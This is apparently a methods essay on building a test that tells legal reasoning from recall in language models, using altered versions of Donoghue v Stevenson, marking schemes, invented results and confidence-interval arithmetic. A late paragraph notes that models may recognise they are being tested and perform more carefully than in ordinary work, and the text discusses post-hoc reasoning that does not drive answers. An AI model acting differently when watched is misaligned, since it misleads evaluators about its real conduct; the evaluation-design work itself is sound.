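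The type of defect matters too. In the Privy Council's *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935), a doctor developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear that contained an irritating chemical. The shop could have looked at the underwear, which was only wrapped in paper, but the manufacturer still owed the doctor a duty of care because no reasonable examination would have revealed the chemical.

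The tester can deal with these problems by stating the rule in the question. The rule might be that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of care unless, when the goods left the factory, it was likely that someone would examine them before use and discover the defect. The original, paraphrase and altered version all include this rule, and the model must apply it even if it would otherwise use a different one. The fresh case has its own rule with a similar structure.

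| Version | Facts | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bottle is dark and sealed, and nobody can see the snail until the drink is poured | The manufacturer owed a duty |
| Paraphrase | A man's sister buys him tomato juice in a sealed cardboard carton that has a dead beetle inside | The manufacturer owed a duty |
| Altered | The bottle is clear and the snail is easy to see. The manufacturer knows that the café owner holds every bottle up to the light before selling it. He checks this one but carelessly misses the snail | The manufacturer owed no duty |
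| Fresh | An invented law makes kiln owners pay for smoke damage to laundry unless the neighbours would probably hear a warning in time to take it in. The kiln's warning bell has been broken for a week | The kiln owner must pay |

Stating the rule means the test no longer measures whether the model can find the right law. But a wrong answer is then much more likely to come from a failure to apply the rule to the facts than from outdated legal knowledge.

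The question should ask only whether the manufacturer owed a duty of care, because a clear bottle also affects whether he was careless. Mrs Donoghue complained that Stevenson should have used clear bottles to make his own inspections easier. In the altered version she could not make that complaint, but Stevenson would find it harder to explain how his staff missed the snail.

Another version can check that the model isn't just reacting to the words "clear" and "inspects". The bottle stays clear and the café owner still checks it, but a colourless chemical replaces the snail. The inspection would no longer reveal the defect, so the manufacturer owes a duty again, as in *Grant*.

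Nwadike and colleagues recommend that test creators also release a program that generates new examples. Here, the program could vary whether the bottle is clear, whether the manufacturer expects an inspection and whether the defect is visible. That gives eight combinations, only one of which removes the duty. If all eight were equally common, a model could score 87.5% by always answering that there was a duty, so the program should produce the exception about half the time.

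### Marking the answers

A grader may give credit to a polished account of a famous judgment even if it doesn't answer the question, so the marking scheme records four things separately.

| Item | What the grader records |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Right or wrong for this version |
| Decisive fact | Absent, mentioned, or used to reach the conclusion |
| Facts from the wrong version | Any statement that is true only of the original, such as that nobody could see into the bottle |
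| Account of the famous case | Present or absent, with no credit either way |

An answer passes only if the model uses the decisive fact to reach the right conclusion. The same standard applies to the original, where the decisive fact is that nobody could examine the drink in its dark, sealed bottle.

Suppose a model answers the altered version with a page about the "neighbour principle", the general duty of care the case is famous for, and concludes that Stevenson owed a duty. That answer fails, even if its history is accurate. An answer that mentions the clear bottle but still follows the original ruling also fails, though the grader records that the model noticed the change.

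Another answer might say that Stevenson owed no duty because Mrs Donoghue had no contract with him. The conclusion is right, but the reason is the older general rule that the dissenting judges wanted to keep. The model has applied a different template, which a grader who looked only at the conclusion would miss.

By contrast, a one-sentence answer can pass, such as "The café owner would probably have checked the bottle and seen the snail, so the manufacturer owed no duty." An answer can also pass if it applies the rule correctly and then criticises it.

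For longer answers, such as a full legal memo, the grader can check each step. Nwadike and colleagues propose two scores. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps, and the verified solution rate is the share of answers in which every step is valid. A memo with nine valid steps out of ten scores 0.9 for step validity and zero for verified solution. The verified solution rate is harsh on long memos, where a minor slip may not affect the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues also advise treating scores as weaker evidence when no program can check the steps and a grader has to apply a written marking scheme instead, as is usually the case in law.

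### What 200 cases can show

The following table shows invented results for a test with 200 cases per cell. Each figure is the percentage of answers that pass, and full thinking has two possible outcomes.

| Setting | Originals | Altered cases | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Full thinking, gap unchanged | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Full thinking, gap smaller | 85 | 80 | 5 |

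Scores on the original cases rise by five points in both outcomes, so a tester who used only those cases couldn't tell the two outcomes apart. The altered cases show whether thinking helps the model with the changed fact in particular or just makes it slightly better overall.

The tester also needs to know how much of the change in the gap could be due to chance. The usual measure is the standard error, which estimates how much a result would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new cases. For a pass rate p based on n cases, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The change in the gap depends on four pass rates. If the cells are independent, the tester adds the four values of p(1 − p), divides by n and takes the square root. For the outcome with the smaller gap:

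standard error = √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 200] = √(0.695 / 200) ≈ 0.059

That is about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for the reduction in the gap is 18 to 42 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole 30-point reduction.

In the outcome where the gap is unchanged, the standard error is also about 6 points, and the interval runs from a 12-point reduction to a 12-point increase. This result rules out a large effect of thinking on the gap, but not a moderate one.

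The calculation treats each cell as a separate set of unrelated cases. This protocol uses the same 200 cases in every cell, so the tester can compare each case with itself across versions and levels of thinking. That makes the comparison more precise, because consistent differences in difficulty between cases cancel out.

In the outcome with the smaller gap, suppose thinking turns 74 altered cases from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. It also turns 14 originals from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. For simplicity, suppose no case changes in both versions. A case counts as +1 if its gap shrinks, which happens when the altered version improves or the original gets worse. It counts as −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if nothing changes. There are then 78 cases at +1, 18 at −1 and 104 at 0. The average is (78 − 18)/200 = 0.30, the same 30 points as before, but the standard error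 is smaller:

standard error = √[((78 + 18)/200 − 0.30²) / 200] = √(0.39 / 200) ≈ 0.044

The interval narrows to between 21 and 39 points. With unrelated cases, the tester would need about 360 per cell instead of 200 to be this precise.

Running each of 200 cases ten times still gives a sample of 200 cases, not 2,000. Repetition reduces the noise from a model's random choice of words, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other cases. Similarly, the eight combinations of bottle, inspection and defect are closely related, so the analysis should count them as one family.

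### Reading the pattern of results

The next table shows what each process should produce.

| Process | Originals and paraphrases | Altered cases | Fresh cases | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | High on originals, lower on paraphrases | Low, with the original conclusion and often its wording | Low | Little |
| Template recall | High on both | Low, with the familiar method or conclusion | High only where the template fits | The gap between originals and altered cases stays |
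| Fast internal computation | High on both | High even with thinking off | High even with thinking off | Little |
| Reasoning that uses the written steps | High on both with full thinking | Low with thinking off, high with full thinking | Low with thinking off, high with full thinking | Large, and changing a step changes the conclusion |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Any level | Any level | Any level | The conclusion stays the same, even when a step changes |

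The term "post-hoc reasoning" describes only how the text relates to the answer, so such reasoning can accompany either form of recall or fast internal computation. A model may also recall some cases and analyse others, so the tester should expect mixtures.

If most of the failures repeat the original conclusion or method, the unchanged 35-point gap in the invented results suggests that the model is recalling a template and that thinking doesn't correct this. If the model fails in many different ways, the altered cases may just be harder.

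If the gap shrinks to five points with thinking on, thinking is clearly helping the model use the changed fact. Its results on the fresh cases with thinking off then indicate why it needed that help. If it also passes only about 45% of them, it probably needs written steps for unfamiliar cases in general, and memory probably contributed to its 80% on the originals. If it passes 80% of them, it can analyse cases of this difficulty without written steps, and its low score on the altered cases suggests that their resemblance to a famous case misled it.

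The tester can also use the memory measure to check whether recall causes the failures. If it does, the gap should be largest for the cases the model remembers best, as Fascendini and colleagues found with riddles. The 200 cases should include obscure judgments as well as famous ones, because the tester can't make this comparison if the model remembers them all equally well.

### Problems with the cases, the graders and the setting

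The altered cases may be harder than the originals. The tester can measure the difference with a human control group whose members don't already know the answers. For the legal cases, these could be students who haven't yet studied negligence, each of whom sees only one version of any case. If they pass 78% of the originals and 74% of the altered cases, difficulty probably accounts for about four points of the model's 35-point gap. The tester can use the same group to check whether the fresh cases are as hard as the originals.

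The control group needs to answer only a sample of the cases. If five people read each of the four versions of 50 cases, the tester needs 1,000 answers, or eight each from 125 people. Practising lawyers would make a useful second group, because they also know the famous case. If they overlook the café owner's inspection as well, trained people make the same mistake as the model.

Altering a case may not change its answer, or may leave more than one defensible answer. If 10% of the alterations don't change the answer, as in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, the answer key would be wrong for 20 of the 200 altered cases, which could lower a perfect model's score by ten percentage points. Two specialists should therefore solve each altered case without seeing the original or the answer key. If they disagree or reach the original conclusion, the tester rewrites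 or drops the case.

Some valid answers will emerge only after people start responding. When Fascendini and colleagues expanded their answer key, the human score on genuine riddles rose from 37% to 51%. A tester who finds such answers should add them to the key for both people and models, and report the results under the original and expanded keys.

A model may also mistake the changed fact for a typo. Stating the fact twice in different ways makes this less likely. For example, the altered case could describe the bottle as clear and later quote the café owner saying he had held it up to the light.

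Human and model graders who know the famous case may favour the familiar answer. One remedy is to have a grader who sees only the model's answer write down its conclusion and the fact it relies on. A second person or program then compares these with the answer key, without seeing the answer itself. The tester can also check graders by including fluent answers that are wrong and clumsy ones that are right. A grader who prefers the fluent ones needs better instructions or should be replaced.

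If the grader is a model, people should check a sample of its marks. Fascendini and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their grader, and a person marked 240 of the same answers. The two agreed at 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but at 0.81 to 0.83 on the type of reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a legal answer uses a fact or merely mentions it is probably about as hard as judging the type of reasoning, so the sample should include plenty of borderline answers. A grader from a company whose models aren't in the test would also be safer.

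Some models may recognise that they are being tested and look for changed details more carefully than they would in ordinary work, which would inflate their scores. To reduce this effect, the tester can present the cases as normal requests, such as an email from a client asking for advice, and mix the versions in random order. Only a quarter of the cases in this protocol are altered, so a model that looks for a change usually won't find one. To measure how much the setting matters, the tester can present half the cases as client emails and half as exam questions. A much larger gap between scores on original and altered cases in the emails would suggest that exam results overstate how carefully the model reads.

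### What an outsider can test

An outsider can run most of this protocol on a commercial model. They only need to be able to send questions, set the level of thinking and turn off web search. The human control group and the marking don't require access to the model.

If users can't switch off a model's thinking, the tester can use the lowest effort level but should label the result "limited". A high score on altered cases at that level doesn't show fast internal computation. If the developer reports the number of thinking tokens, the tester should record it for every answer.

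Hidden or summarised reasoning is a bigger problem. Nwadike and colleagues rank evidence of reasoning by how much of the process a study tests. At the lowest level, a study reports only whether answers are right. At the next, it also presents the written reasoning, and at the highest, it checks whether the steps are valid. They also recommend changing steps to see whether the answer depends on them. An outsider who sees only a summary can't do any of these checks on the model's actual steps. The comparisons between versions still work, because they depend only on the answers.

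An outsider can run a separate experiment on the steps that the model writes in its answer. The tester switches thinking off where possible and asks for an analysis followed by a conclusion. The tester then changes a step in the analysis, gives the edited analysis to the model in a new conversation and asks for the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues call the share of changes that have the expected effect the intervention faithfulness rate. If eight out of ten changes reverse the conclusion as they should, the rate is 80%.

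It's better to edit a step that makes a judgement the facts leave open, such as whether a busy café owner would probably have noticed a small snail. If the tester instead changes "clear" to "opaque" while the question still describes a clear bottle, a careful model should reject the edited step. Even with a well-chosen step, the result applies only to the visible analysis. The model may use its hidden reasoning differently, and it may trust text less when someone else supplies it.

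An outsider can repeat the protocol on an open model and add a probe to find out whether the original conclusion was present inside the model before it wrote anything, but a commercial model may work differently.

Outside testers also have to keep their cases out of later training data. They should ask the company to agree not to retain the cases, and should hold back some of the altered and fresh ones for testing the next model.
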